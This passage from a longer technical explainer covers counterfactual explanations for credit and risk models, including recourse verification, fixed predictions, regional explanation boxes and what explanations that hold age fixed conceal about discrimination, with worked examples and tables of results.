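Without the final step, MaxBox had the highest precision, followed by MAIRE. PRIM's boxes had the largest coverage on average but also included points with other predictions. The researchers conclude that all three did better than Anchors, although several of the differences in coverage were not statistically significant. The final step improved coverage and precision for every method and reduced the differences between them. It required many extra model calls, about 57,000 on average, and most boxes could still have grown in some direction afterwards.

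None of these experiments fixed a feature. The researchers recommend user constraints for data with many features, but they tested only data with few. The benchmark therefore shows how well the adapted methods find boxes in general, but not how much wider the boxes become when users fix features or whether the final step respects the constraint.

Fixing features should make the search easier if the program generates its own points. A thousand points spread over three features give about ten levels of each, while the same number spread over two features gives about 32, so the program can locate the edges of a box more precisely. With training data alone, fixing features probably makes the search harder, since few real customers share the person's fixed values. The benchmark included both sources of data, so adding runs with one, two or three fixed features would have been a small extension.

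### Rules and boxes for approval

Fixing a feature also loosens a rule that guarantees approval. With debt at most 10, an income of 40 is enough at age 30, while the earlier rule for every age requires 52. The lowest sufficient income is 70 minus the person's age, so older people benefit more. It is 50 for B, who is 20, and 10 for a 60-year-old. An 18-year-old gains nothing, because the general rule already assumes age 18, the least favourable age.

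The method of Dandl and colleagues cannot find A's approval box directly, because it requires the person to be inside the box and A is not yet approved. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for a box some distance away from the person. They solve

minimise d(x, x̂) subject to approval of x + s for every s in S,

where x̂ is the person and x is the centre of the box. S contains every shift of up to ρ in each feature, so the user sets the size of the box through ρ and the search finds the nearest place where it fits. In their example, an applicant learns that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would lead to approval.

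The algorithm alternates between two problems. Suppose A's age is fixed, ρ is 3, and the search changes only income. The program first finds the nearest approved point, which has an income of 40. It then finds the worst shift, which lowers income by 3, raises debt by 3, and drops the score to 54. It adds this shift to its conditions and solves the first problem again, which now gives an income of 46. The worst case is then an income of 43 and a debt of 13, with a score of exactly 60, so the program stops. A can earn from 43 to 49 and owe from 7 to 13 and still be approved.

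Such a method must exclude a fixed feature from the shifts as well as from the recommended change. If the program kept A's age at 30 in the centre of the box but still allowed shifts of three years, it would guard against A being 27 and require an income of 49. Maragno and colleagues treat categorical features as immutable and guard only against shifts in numerical ones. They prove that their algorithm finds the nearest suitable box for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. Unlike an interpretable regional descriptor, this box is only as large as the user requested, and a larger one may fit.

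### The nearest box in a tree model

In models that combine decision trees, the trees' thresholds already divide the possible customers into boxes within which the decision never changes, so a program does not have to construct approval boxes. The nearest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest box with the desired decision. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) use this in *Counterfactual Maps* to answer many applicants quickly. They extract the boxes once for each model and store them in an index, so the program only has to look up the nearest box with the desired decision for each person.

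The distance to a box is easy to calculate. If feature k runs from a_k to b_k in the box and the person's value is x_k, the person has to change it by

max(0, a_k − x_k, x_k − b_k),

which is zero if the value already lies in the interval. Suppose a tree model imitates the lender, and these three of its approval boxes are the nearest to A.

| Approval box | Age | Income | Debt | Changes for A | Sum of the changes |
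|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 to 75 | 30 to 100 | 0 to 10 | age +10 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 to under 40 | 42 to 100 | 0 to 10 | income +12 | 12 |
| 3 | 28 to under 40 | 35 to under 42 | 0 to 1 | income +5, debt −9 | 14 |

Box 1 is the nearest, so the program would again advise A to be 40. Khouna and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. When it builds the index, the program can exclude boxes that violate a constraint, or the user can give a feature more weight in the distance when asking for an explanation. With a weight of 1.5 on age, box 1 is 15 away, so the program returns box 2 and A's age stays the same.

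The first way suits rules that are the same for everyone, such as a ban on impossible combinations. It does not suit age, because removing box 1, which A cannot reach, would also remove it for people who are already 45. Judging from how the index works, it would be simpler to filter during the lookup and skip every box that does not contain the person's own age. The proof that the lookup finds the nearest box relies on a group of boxes never being further away than its nearest member, and this remains true if the program treats forbidden boxes as infinitely far away.

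Weights can be changed for each person without rebuilding the index, but like any penalty, they discourage a change without preventing it. If every approval box required an age other than the person's own, the program would still return one of those boxes. Because the search is exact, a large enough weight makes this case easy to detect. A's income and debt can change by at most 110 in total, so if ages are whole years and each year of change has a weight above 110, the program will change A's age only when no approval box contains A's present age.

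The index groups nearby boxes together, then combines those groups into larger ones. The program first calculates the distance to the large groups and ignores any group that is further away than the best box found so far. For a breast-cancer dataset, the index had about 2.5 million entries, and the program visited around 2,700 of them per person.

Khouna and colleagues compared their method with OCEAN, an earlier exact method that solves a new optimisation problem for every person. The models in the next table are random forests with 100 trees, each at most five questions deep.

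| Dataset | Features | Building the index | 1,000 explanations with the index | 1,000 explanations with OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6 | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 619 s |
| FICO (credit) | 10 | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | 1,273 s |
| Seeds | 7 | 120 s | 8.5 s | 5,069 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 467 s | 32.1 s | 42,983 s |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 557 s | 45.2 s | 1,143 s |

Each lookup takes 1 to 45 milliseconds, fast enough for an applicant to change a constraint and see a new answer at once. Building the index saves time overall after about 500 people for the breast-cancer data and after 11 for the diabetes data. An approximate method called LIRE was faster on four of the five datasets, but on three of those its explanations were on average 2.3 to 3.4 times as far from the person as necessary.

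Preparation becomes slow for larger models. Building the breast-cancer index took almost two hours with 1,000 trees up to ten questions deep. A second version stops after extracting a chosen number of boxes and leaves the rest of the space unresolved. For each person, it compares the distance U to the nearest known approval box with the distance L to the nearest unresolved region. If U is no greater than L, nothing in the unresolved part can be closer, so the answer is certainly the best. Otherwise, the best answer may be closer by at most U − L. With a limit of one million boxes, preparation took three minutes, and the program could certify every answer in the tests as the nearest. With a limit of 10,000, the answers for the diabetes data were about 70 per cent further away than necessary, and the program could certify no more than 1 per cent of them.

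The experiments tested three ways of measuring distance but never froze a feature, so the published times apply only when every feature can change. Freezing age could speed up a lookup, because the program can skip whole groups of boxes that do not contain the person's age. It could also slow the lookup down, because the nearest permitted box is often further away and the program has to rule out more boxes first. The second version might also need a higher limit, because it extracts boxes with many training points first and may not yet have resolved the boxes permitted for someone with an unusual combination of fixed features.

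## What if no valid counterfactual is left?

Constraints can rule out every valid counterfactual. When applicant A's age was fixed at 30 and A could earn at most 5 more and repay at most 3, A's best possible score was 58, which is too low for approval. A decision like this, which no permitted change can alter, is called a fixed prediction. What A cannot change is a sufficient reason for the refusal, in the sense used earlier.

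Real models make fixed predictions too. According to *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, a model that helped allocate donor livers in the United Kingdom excluded all young patients, however ill they were.

### "None found" and "none exists"

A prediction may still be changeable even if a search finds no valid counterfactual. Kothari and colleagues therefore study recourse verification, which tests whether a person can get the desired decision through any permitted change. A verification method may answer "yes" only if it finds a permitted change that works, and "no" only if it proves that none exists. Otherwise it must abstain, for example when a search stops early or the change it proposes breaks a constraint.

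They tested DiCE on credit data from the US company FICO, using a model that combines many decision trees. It found no counterfactual for 42.7 per cent of the people whom the model refused, and its error message suggested trying different settings. About half of these people had a fixed prediction. The rest, 21.1 per cent of everyone refused, could have got approval by making a change that DiCE missed.

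### Listing every point within reach

To prove that a prediction is fixed, Kothari and colleagues list the person's reachable set, which contains every combination of feature values the person can get to under the constraints. Their program starts the list with the person's current point. A solver finds the smallest permitted change, and the program adds the resulting point to the list and excludes that change from later searches. It repeats this until the solver proves that no permitted change remains. The program then runs the model on every point in the list. If every point is denied, the prediction is fixed.

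Suppose incomes and debts are whole numbers and A faces the limits above. A's income can be anything from 30 to 35 and A's debt anything from 7 to 10, which gives 24 points. The solver finds 23 changes and then reports that none is left. The lender refuses all 24 points, so A has a fixed prediction.

These lists grow quickly. An applicant with 20 yes-or-no features that can change freely can reach more than a million points. The program therefore splits the features into groups with no constraints between them, lists the values of each group separately, and combines the lists. For A, the solver only has to find six incomes and four debts. If A put a fifth of any raise towards the debt, the program would have to list income and debt together.

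When a list is still too long, the program can stop early. One approved point on a partial list proves that a person has a way to approval, but finding none there doesn't prove that no way exists.

The list depends on the constraints, not the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to test every model it considers. Sometimes the lender can skip running the model. Suppose the data contain 100 people who repaid their loans, 30 of whom have feature values within an applicant's reach. If a model wrongly refuses only 20 of the 100, it must approve at least ten of those 30, so the applicant has a way to get approved. Kothari and colleagues prove this in general, although it helps only when the data contain enough such people.

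Nobody can list every possible income if income can take any value in a range, so Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, test a random sample of reachable points. If no point in a large enough sample leads to approval, they conclude that less than a chosen share of all reachable points does. The sample size follows from the formula that Havasi and colleagues use to test boxes. With a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, 29 points are enough to show that the share is below 10 per cent, and 299 are enough to show that it is below 1 per cent.

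However, a sample can miss every valid counterfactual when only a small share of the options work. Suppose A can change only the debt, to any whole amount from 0 to 50. Only one of these 51 amounts, a debt of 0, leads to approval. A sample of 29 points would miss it more than half the time. The test's result, that few of A's options work, would then be correct, but a lender would be wrong to conclude that none do.

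### When the most accurate model shuts people out

Kothari and colleagues use a small example to show that even a well-trained model can make fixed predictions. In the example, a lender has data on 150 past customers but knows only whether each had applied before and was at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes but never back.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision | Errors |
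|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | approve | 10 |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | approve | 11 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | approve | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | refuse | 15 |

The 42 people in the last row can't move to any other row, so they can't do anything to reverse their refusal, even though 15 of them repaid. Anyone who applies again after turning 60 will be in the same position.

The most accurate model makes 48 errors and is right about 68 per cent of customers. The 42 can reach only their present point, so the lender can make approval possible for them only by approving them as they are. That adds 12 errors and lowers the accuracy to 60 per cent. The lender would then be approving everyone, so the model would be pointless.

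### How common are fixed predictions in lending?

Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three credit datasets and applied only constraints they considered true of everybody. The next table gives the share of refused people whose refusal was fixed. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

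| Dataset | Model | Fixed, % of refusals | AUC on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 22.2 | 0.788 |
| FICO | XGBoost | 22.3 | 0.788 |
| FICO | Random forest | 31.3 | 0.785 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 7.4 | 0.760 |
| German credit | XGBoost | 7.1 | 0.761 |
| German credit | Random forest | 28.6 | 0.794 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6 | 0.844 |
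| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5 | 0.844 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2 | 0.793 |

No kind of model is safest everywhere. The random forest has the most fixed refusals on two datasets and almost none on the third.

The shares also depend on which features the researchers fixed, and some of those choices are disputable. In the German data, they fixed the amount and duration of the loan. But an applicant can usually ask for a smaller loan, and Budde and colleagues treat both features as changeable. Letting applicants change them could only lower the share of fixed refusals. The test also leaves out personal limits that many people face, and including those could only raise the share.

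Most fixed predictions appear only when the software enforces constraints beyond simple immutability. Kothari and colleagues tested this with the logistic regression model on the FICO data, adding constraints in stages.

| Constraints enforced | Refused people with no permitted change that works | Refused people who get impossible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable features, whole numbers, upper and lower limits | 0.1% | 95.5% |
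| The same, plus one-way limits | 14.1% | 41.1% |
| The same, plus links between features | 22.2% | 0% |

The first two rows come from the method of Ustun and colleagues, which is exact for linear models but checks each feature separately. The last row comes from reachable sets. Some features in these data are linked. For example, the dataset records card balances in several yes-or-no columns, such as "at least 20 per cent of the limit" and "at least 50 per cent". A search that ignores this link can propose a balance that is at least 50 per cent of the limit but not at least 20 per cent.

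With only the simplest constraints, almost everyone seems to have a way to get approved, but nearly all the advice is impossible to follow. Even with one-way limits, about 8 per cent of refused applicants get advice even though no permitted change would help them.

The next table shows loopholes (advice that breaks a constraint) and blindspots (missed changes) for logistic regression, as shares of all refused people.

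| Dataset | Ustun and colleagues' method: loopholes | Ustun and colleagues' method: blindspots | DiCE: loopholes | DiCE: blindspots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| German credit | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

Across all three kinds of model, loopholes affected between 2.2 and 57.7 per cent of people who were refused, and blindspots affected up to 21.1 per cent. Both methods can enforce limits on single features, so the loopholes came from links between features. Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots because the advice looks normal. With DiCE on the FICO data, about 27 per cent of people got advice that changed five or more features at once, and few readers would notice that such a combination cannot occur.

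### Boxes in which nobody has a way out

A lender can test every customer in its files and still miss a future customer with a fixed prediction. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* presents ReVer, a method that tests whole regions. A region is confined if everyone who could be in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if everyone who could be in it can reach the desired decision. ReVer searches for the largest confined box, measuring size by adding up the box's width along each feature as a share of that feature's full range. This way, a box with one fixed feature does not have a size of zero.

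Suppose all the lender's customers can earn at most 5 more and repay at most 3, and that nobody's age can change. Consider the box with ages from 18 to 30, incomes from 0 to 30 and debts from 9 to 50. For anyone in it,

- age is at most 30,
- the new income is at most 30 + 5 = 35,
- the new debt is at least 9 − 3 = 6.

Together, these limits cap the new score at 35 − 6 + 30 = 59. Approval requires at least 60, so the box is confined. The proof covers every possible customer in the box without testing any of them.

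ReVer relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem that guarantees a proof of this kind exists for linear conditions. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying each one by a suitable nonnegative number and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, such as 60 ≤ 59. The list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. In the example, every multiplier is 1. If the lender counted income twice, the multiplier for the income limit would be 2. ReVer's solver searches for the largest box that has a certificate, choosing the box's edges and the multipliers together. It can then exclude that box and look for another.

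The lemma covers only features that can take any value in a range. For a yes-or-no feature, a value of 0.5 might satisfy the inequalities even though neither 0 nor 1 does. A program could check every combination of yes-or-no values separately, but the FICO data have 42 such features, which give more than four trillion combinations. The researchers prove that many common constraints make these separate checks unnecessary, and they need only four checks for the FICO data.

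ReVer works only for linear models, because the condition for approval must also be a linear inequality. A tree ensemble can be written as a much larger set of conditions, but the researchers expect the resulting problem to be too hard for the current method.

ReVer was compared with simpler audits that check individual points. The tests used two of the credit datasets and data about Twitter accounts, where the desired decision is "not a bot". Each population was divided into groups whose members have the same immutable features.

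| | FICO | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups tested | 155 | 715 | 20 |
| Responsive groups | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.0% |
| Confined groups | 0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Training-data audit misses a fixed prediction | 37.4% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Audit of 100 random points misses one | 12.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Training-data audit wrongly reports a confined group | 0.6% | 1.1% | 20.0% |
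| ReVer's average time per group | 4.7 s | 0.13 s | 0.07 s |

The paper uses "blindspot" and "loophole" differently from the other work described here. In the paper, a blindspot is a group that an audit reports as responsive although someone in it has a fixed prediction, and a loophole is a group that an audit reports as confined although someone in it can change their prediction. ReVer produced no blindspots or loopholes.

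Many of the missed fixed predictions belonged to people who could exist but did not appear in the data. In the half of the data that the researchers had set aside, only 1.9 per cent of the FICO groups and 3.1 per cent of the Give Me Some Credit groups contained a real person with a missed fixed prediction. A lender with far more customers than these datasets cover would probably meet more such people.

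### Two groups in Pennsylvania

Because ReVer needs no personal data, an outsider can use it to audit any linear model whose formula is public. The researchers applied it to Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which courts can consult when sentencing offenders. The instrument adds up points for features such as age, gender and criminal record, and classifies a total below 5 as low risk.

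The audit fixed age and gender but allowed everything else to change, including past and present convictions, which nobody can undo in reality. This tested whether age and gender alone could rule out a low-risk score, even for someone with the most favourable record possible. ReVer found two groups for which they did. The paper gives men aged 21 to 25 as an example of a confined region, and Cheon and colleagues report the same result for men under 21.

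The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* defines low, typical and high risk categories. About 78 per cent of offenders are "typical risk", with scores from 5 to just under 12, and only about 4 per cent are high risk. A young man who cannot be low risk may therefore still be typical, so Cheon and colleagues go too far when they describe the instrument as predicting that every man under 21 will reoffend.

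The practical effect is also narrower than a prediction of reoffending would suggest. Under Section 305.5 of the Pennsylvania Code, the sentencing form recommends that the court get more information about low-risk and high-risk offenders, but makes no such recommendation for typical ones. The information is partly meant to help courts find candidates for alternative sentences. A young man with a very light record may not get this recommendation because of his age and gender.

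The state's sentencing commission found that removing gender would make the instrument less accurate for women without changing its accuracy for men. The instrument would classify too few women as low-risk and too many as high-risk.

### What can be done about a fixed prediction?

The simplest response is to tell the person, whether or not the law requires it. A proof that no permitted change will lead to approval can save an applicant wasted effort. The message should also say if the passage of time could alter the result, since a refusal that can't be reversed today may be reversible in two years, when the applicant is older or an old default no longer counts.

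Another response is to relax a constraint, starting with those that are only preferences. For example, a cap on the number of changed features makes advice easier to read, but it doesn't justify telling someone that nothing will help. Limits on amounts may also be negotiable. If A could repay 5 instead of 3, the best score would be 35 − 5 + 30 = 60, and A would get the loan.

Relaxing an immutability constraint can show why no valid counterfactual is left, although it does not make the person any more able to change. Cheon and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether people released from prison in New York State will be arrested again within three years. They allowed each person's record of earlier arrests to be reduced to zero, while holding features such as age fixed. For the 5,084 people whose predictions could not be changed under these constraints, they then relaxed one constraint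 at a time. Letting age at release or the record of drug abuse change helped most, which suggests that the model relied on these features so heavily that even having no earlier arrests could not outweigh them.

The paper reports that predictions were fixed for 17.3 per cent of the people the model predicted would reoffend. But the 5,084 people with fixed predictions are 17.3 per cent of all 29,400 people in the data, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher.

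When people disagree about which constraints are right, Kothari and colleagues suggest testing only the ones everybody accepts. If a person's prediction is fixed even under those, the disagreement does not matter for them. For others it can matter a lot. Yahyati and colleagues tested several sets of constraints and found that under the restrictive ones, only 72 per cent of cases had a way to reach the desired decision, even before they compressed the model.

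A lender can also change the model. On the FICO data, using XGBoost instead of a random forest would lower the share of fixed refusals from 31.3 to 22.3 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Replacing "has ever defaulted" with "has defaulted recently", as Ustun and colleagues proposed, turns a permanent obstacle into a temporary one. Dropping a feature entirely is cruder. In the example with 150 customers, dropping either age or earlier applications would make approving everyone the most accurate option, with the same 12 extra errors as before.

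### Training a model to rely less on immutable features

*Counterfactual Training* tries to address the problem while the model is still learning. At each stage, the program searches for counterfactuals for some of the people in the data and compares these counterfactuals with real people who have the desired outcome. It then adjusts the model so that future counterfactuals look more like those real people. If age is immutable, the program first replaces the real person's age with the counterfactual's, so that a difference in age does not count. Counterfactuals can then become more realistic only through the other features, which should make the model rely more on those features and less on age.

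This provably works when the model is linear, each feature follows a bell curve within each class, and the features vary independently and by the same amount in every class. At least one changeable feature must also help to tell the classes apart. Protecting an immutable feature then makes the model less sensitive to it relative to the other features. Real credit data rarely meet these conditions, since income and debt, for example, usually vary together.

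The researchers therefore also tested the method on small neural networks with nine datasets. When they held the protected features fixed, counterfactual training made the average distance to a valid counterfactual about 18 per cent shorter than ordinary training did. The change varied widely between datasets, as the results for the four with a protected age feature show. In each pair of figures, the first is for ordinary training and the second for counterfactual training.

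| Dataset | Change in distance | Sensitivity to age | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | −44% | 0.05, 0.04 | 100%, 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16, 0.71 | 100%, 97% |
| US census | −4%, not significant | 0.74, 0.48 | 99%, 70% |
| Credit card defaults | +18% | 0.20, 0.00 | 100%, 74% |

The two credit datasets do not fit the theory well. In the credit card default data, the model stopped using age, but counterfactuals became more distant. In Give Me Some Credit, counterfactuals became much closer, although the model appeared to rely on age more. The researchers suggest that requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can outweigh the benefit of protecting age, and that the data may violate the assumptions of their proof.

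The last column matters most to someone who may have no valid counterfactual. On the census and card data, the search failed for more than a quarter of people after counterfactual training, but for almost nobody after ordinary training. The researchers say that longer searches would succeed more often, and that the method deliberately removes easy but unrealistic solutions. Their experiments cannot show whether any of these people lack a valid counterfactual, because a search can fail even when one exists. Running a verification method on both models would show whether the training had created valid counterfactuals for some people or eliminated them for others.

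Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. The researchers warn that a model can still pick up a protected feature through related ones. For example, a model that ignores age may use the length of a person's account history instead. They add that a company could misuse the method by making a model rely more on features, such as education, that disadvantaged people find harder to change.

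### When should a prediction be fixed?

In some settings, the designer wants a prediction that cannot be changed. For example, a platform that detects automated accounts does not want their owners to escape detection by posting less or liking more posts. Kothari and colleagues note that the same verification test works here with the goal reversed. The action set describes what an attacker could do, and the platform wants the test to show that none of these actions would change the prediction.

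An easy way to guarantee that answer is to use only features that the attacker cannot change, but this discards much of the information. Cheon and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of choosing a model for detecting Twitter bots.

| How the model was chosen | AUC | Predictions open to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.763 | 60.0% |
| Immutable features only | 0.570 | 0% |
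| Test with simplified constraints | 0.754 | 57.1% |
| Test with the full constraints | 0.727 | 9.9% |

With the full constraints, only 76 of 901 candidate models passed, but the best of these lost little accuracy. The test with simplified constraints gave false assurance, since it classified none of the chosen model's predictions as open to manipulation when more than half were.

Lenders share some of these worries. If opening a second bank account reverses a refusal, applicants may open one without becoming any more likely to repay. A lender could reasonably want a refusal to stand after changes like this, but want a higher income or a smaller debt to be able to reverse it. To check both, it would have to run the test twice, with a different set of permitted changes each time.

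Avoiding fixed refusals lowered a lender's accuracy by eight percentage points in the example with 150 customers, but did not lower it in the comparison of models on the FICO data. On Give Me Some Credit, moving from XGBoost to a random forest would almost eliminate fixed refusals but lower the AUC from 0.844 to 0.793. These comparisons cover only a few models, none of them trained to avoid fixed predictions, so a wider search might find a better compromise, as it did for the Twitter bots.

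The loss in accuracy can be small because the model only has to approve some point that people can reach, rather than approve them as they are now. If few current applicants are at that point, the decision there hardly affects measured accuracy, but the lender will also have little evidence that people who get there will repay.

The measurements also favour refusal, because lenders learn whether people repay only if they approve them. Someone with a fixed refusal can therefore never show that the model was wrong. Kothari and colleagues argue that keeping access open may for this reason have smaller drawbacks than it seems, and that access is worth protecting in areas such as lending and hiring even if it has some.

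## What does an explanation hide when it leaves out features that cannot change?

If the software keeps age fixed, it advises applicant B, who is 20, earns 30 and owes 10, to raise income to 50. This advice is correct, and B can act on it because it doesn't require a change in age. But it doesn't show that the lender would approve a 40-year-old with the same income and debt, so B can't tell from it that age counted against the application.

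### Advice, complaints and discrimination

Helping people do better next time can conflict with the other purposes of an explanation, which are to let them contest the decision and to reveal discrimination:

1. A counterfactual explanation names only the features that change.
2. If the search keeps age fixed, the explanation cannot name age.
3. The decision may still have depended on age, as B's did.
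4. To object to the use of age, B has to know that it mattered.

An explanation can therefore give B good advice and still leave B unable to object. The first two points follow from the definitions. The third depends on the model, since holding age fixed would hide nothing if the lender ignored age. The fourth is disputable, because B might guess from the application form that age affects the decision, though the form would not show that being 20 years older would have been enough for approval.

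The same problem affects people who want to correct a mistake. Suppose B is really 40, and a clerk entered the wrong year of birth. With age fixed, B learns from the explanation only that earning 20 more would change the decision, when correcting the record would be enough.

Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations might conceal a decision's dependence on characteristics such as race and lead people to believe that factors under their control determined the result. They contrast these explanations with the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. Counterfactuals offer guidance, while a list of principal reasons is closer to a justification, which people deserve even if they can't act on it. The features that nobody can change may be the ones a justification should name.

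The official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on these notices, suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. One is to name the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the invented lender's applicants are spread evenly over all possible ages, incomes and debts.

| Factor | B's points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
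| Age | 20 | 46.5 | −26.5 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Debt | −10 | −25 | +15 |

Age is B's largest shortfall, so it would come first on the list, but the counterfactual with age fixed leaves it out. However, B could not learn from the list "age, income" that an income of 50 would be enough. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either of the suggested methods.

### Could the lender give two explanations?

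The lender can run the search twice, once with the immutable features fixed and once with them free. B would then learn that the lender would have approved B with an income of 50, or at age 40. B could use the first result to plan and the second to object to the lender's use of age.

However, a search with age free changes age only if that is the nearest way to approval. If we divide age differences by 12 and income differences by 10, as in the first section, 20 more years add 1.67 to the distance and 20 more in income adds 2, so the search changes age. If we divided age differences by 8, the 20 years would add 2.5, and both searches would raise B's income instead. To show the role of age reliably, the second search should keep income and debt fixed and vary only age.

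Even that search can miss the role of age. A 20-year-old who earns nothing and owes 30 would score only 45 even at 75, so no counterfactual that changes only age leads to approval. Yet age lowers this applicant's score by as many points as it lowers B's, and a comparison with the average would still reveal this effect. The second explanation may therefore work better if it states how much each immutable feature counted instead of giving another counterfactual.

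Barocas and colleagues discuss broader versions of this idea, such as showing people several different counterfactuals or letting them try out changes in an interactive tool. They find these approaches promising but warn that enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. Companies that worry about trade secrets or manipulation are therefore unlikely to offer them freely. Very few answers are enough to reconstruct a simple model. B's two explanations show that a year of age counts as much as one unit of income. If a third showed that B could also earn 45 and owe 5, anyone who knew that the lender used a weighted sum could work out the whole rule. A model made of hundreds of decision trees would take far more answers, so the risk of reconstruction is a weak reason to refuse a second explanation of such a model's decision.

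Testing a model on thousands of people gives better evidence of discrimination than one person's refusal, so one could also argue that explanations need not reveal discrimination because auditors can find it. But auditors need access to the model or its decisions, and B may have no reason to ask for an audit without knowing that age mattered. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders at least to disclose how they generate their explanations. For B, one extra sentence could be enough: "We kept your age fixed in this advice, but it also lowered your score."

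### Reasons that cannot help

Lenders can also make the opposite mistake and name features that give the applicant no way to get approved. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that companies typically choose the reasons in their refusal letters with methods such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between a person's prediction and a typical one, and divides it among the features. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the person, and treats the features with the largest weights as the most important. For a weighted sum like the lender's, with all applicants as the baseline, SHAP would give the differences in the table above, so it would rank age as the main reason for B's refusal.

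That is a fair description of the decision but useless as advice. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. For feature j, the score is

μ_j(x) = P(f(x + a) = desired decision | a is a permitted change to feature j).

A feature's score is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that lead to approval. Any automatic side effects on other features count as part of the change. The score ranges from 0, when no permitted change to the feature is enough by itself, to 1, when every permitted change is.

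In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor.

| Feature | Permitted new values | Values that lead to approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | yes | yes | 1 |
| Age | none | none | 0 |

An explanation based on these scores would name the guarantor first, then the loans, and leave out age.

The researchers tested how often SHAP and LIME name features that would help. They used the three credit datasets from the previous section and named up to four features for each refused person, the number the US consumer finance regulator recommends. They also tested "action-aware" versions, which skip features that nobody can change. The table shows the share of explanations in which changing any one of the named features alone could not lead to approval. The last column gives the lowest share any method could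 achieve, because some people have no single change that works.

| Dataset | Model | SHAP | LIME | Action-aware SHAP | Action-aware LIME | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 82.3% | 93.2% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 100% | 91.7% | 65.1% | 59.4% | 25.8% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 99.1% | 100% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 31.8% |
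| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 56.0% | 27.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 43.3% | 41.8% | 30.6% | 31.6% | 24.0% |

The last column shows that some of these failures would occur with any method that names single features. On the FICO data with logistic regression, SHAP named nothing useful for 77.3 per cent of people, but no such method could have helped 59 per cent. SHAP named at least one useful feature for more than half of the other 41 per cent. On the German data, the failure comes from SHAP itself. With logistic regression, about three-quarters of refused people had a single change that would work, and SHAP did not name one for any of them.

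Leaving out immutable features helped most on the German data, where people can change only nine of the 36 features. Many of the remaining suggestions were still useless, because changing a feature may not affect the decision enough to reverse it. With logistic regression on the FICO data, only 0.2 per cent of the lists from action-aware SHAP consisted entirely of features that would each be enough to reverse the decision if changed alone.

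The lists based on responsiveness scores always did, but this should not count as an experimental success because they leave out every feature with a score of 0 by design. The drawback is that people whom no single change would help get no list. They made up 59 per cent of those refused in the same FICO test.

### What single-feature scores miss

Some people can get approved only by changing several features together. With logistic regression, this was true of 36.8 per cent of refused people in the FICO data, 18.3 per cent in the German data and 12 per cent in Give Me Some Credit. In the earlier case where B can earn at most 45, income and debt both score 0, although changing both would get B the loan. Someone with a fixed prediction also scores 0 on every feature. Cheon and colleagues suggest checking whether a person needs a joint change or has a fixed prediction. They would warn people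 who need a joint change not to treat the features separately. If the prediction is fixed, they would withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators.

The score also doesn't reflect how hard a change is. Like Amoukou and Brunel's rule method, it favours features for which many values work. If A's income and debt could each take any whole value in the lender's ranges, income would score 0.61 and debt only 0.02, even if A found repaying debt easier than raising income. The researchers describe a version that accounts for how hard changes are for each person, but they don't use it in their experiments.

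A list of feature names also leaves out the size and direction of the change. The researchers examined this using an XGBoost model on a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept the exact numbers. One applicant was using 99 per cent of the available credit. Reducing this to 66 per cent would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55 per cent would not. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approved through income only by earning at least 581 less, whereas anyone told only that "income" was the reason would try to earn more.

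Fewer than 7 per cent of the SHAP and LIME explanations in that test named at least one feature that worked by itself, kept working beyond some threshold, and worked in the direction people would expect. The researchers suggest stating thresholds where a feature does not behave this way, which would make the list of features more like a counterfactual explanation.

None of these improvements helps B object to the use of age. B's age has a score of 0 because it cannot change, so the list would include only income. People whose refusal would stand whatever they changed would fare worse under the proposal to withhold explanations. If age alone guaranteed the refusal, the applicant would have a strong interest in contesting it but would get no explanation.

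### What US lenders must disclose

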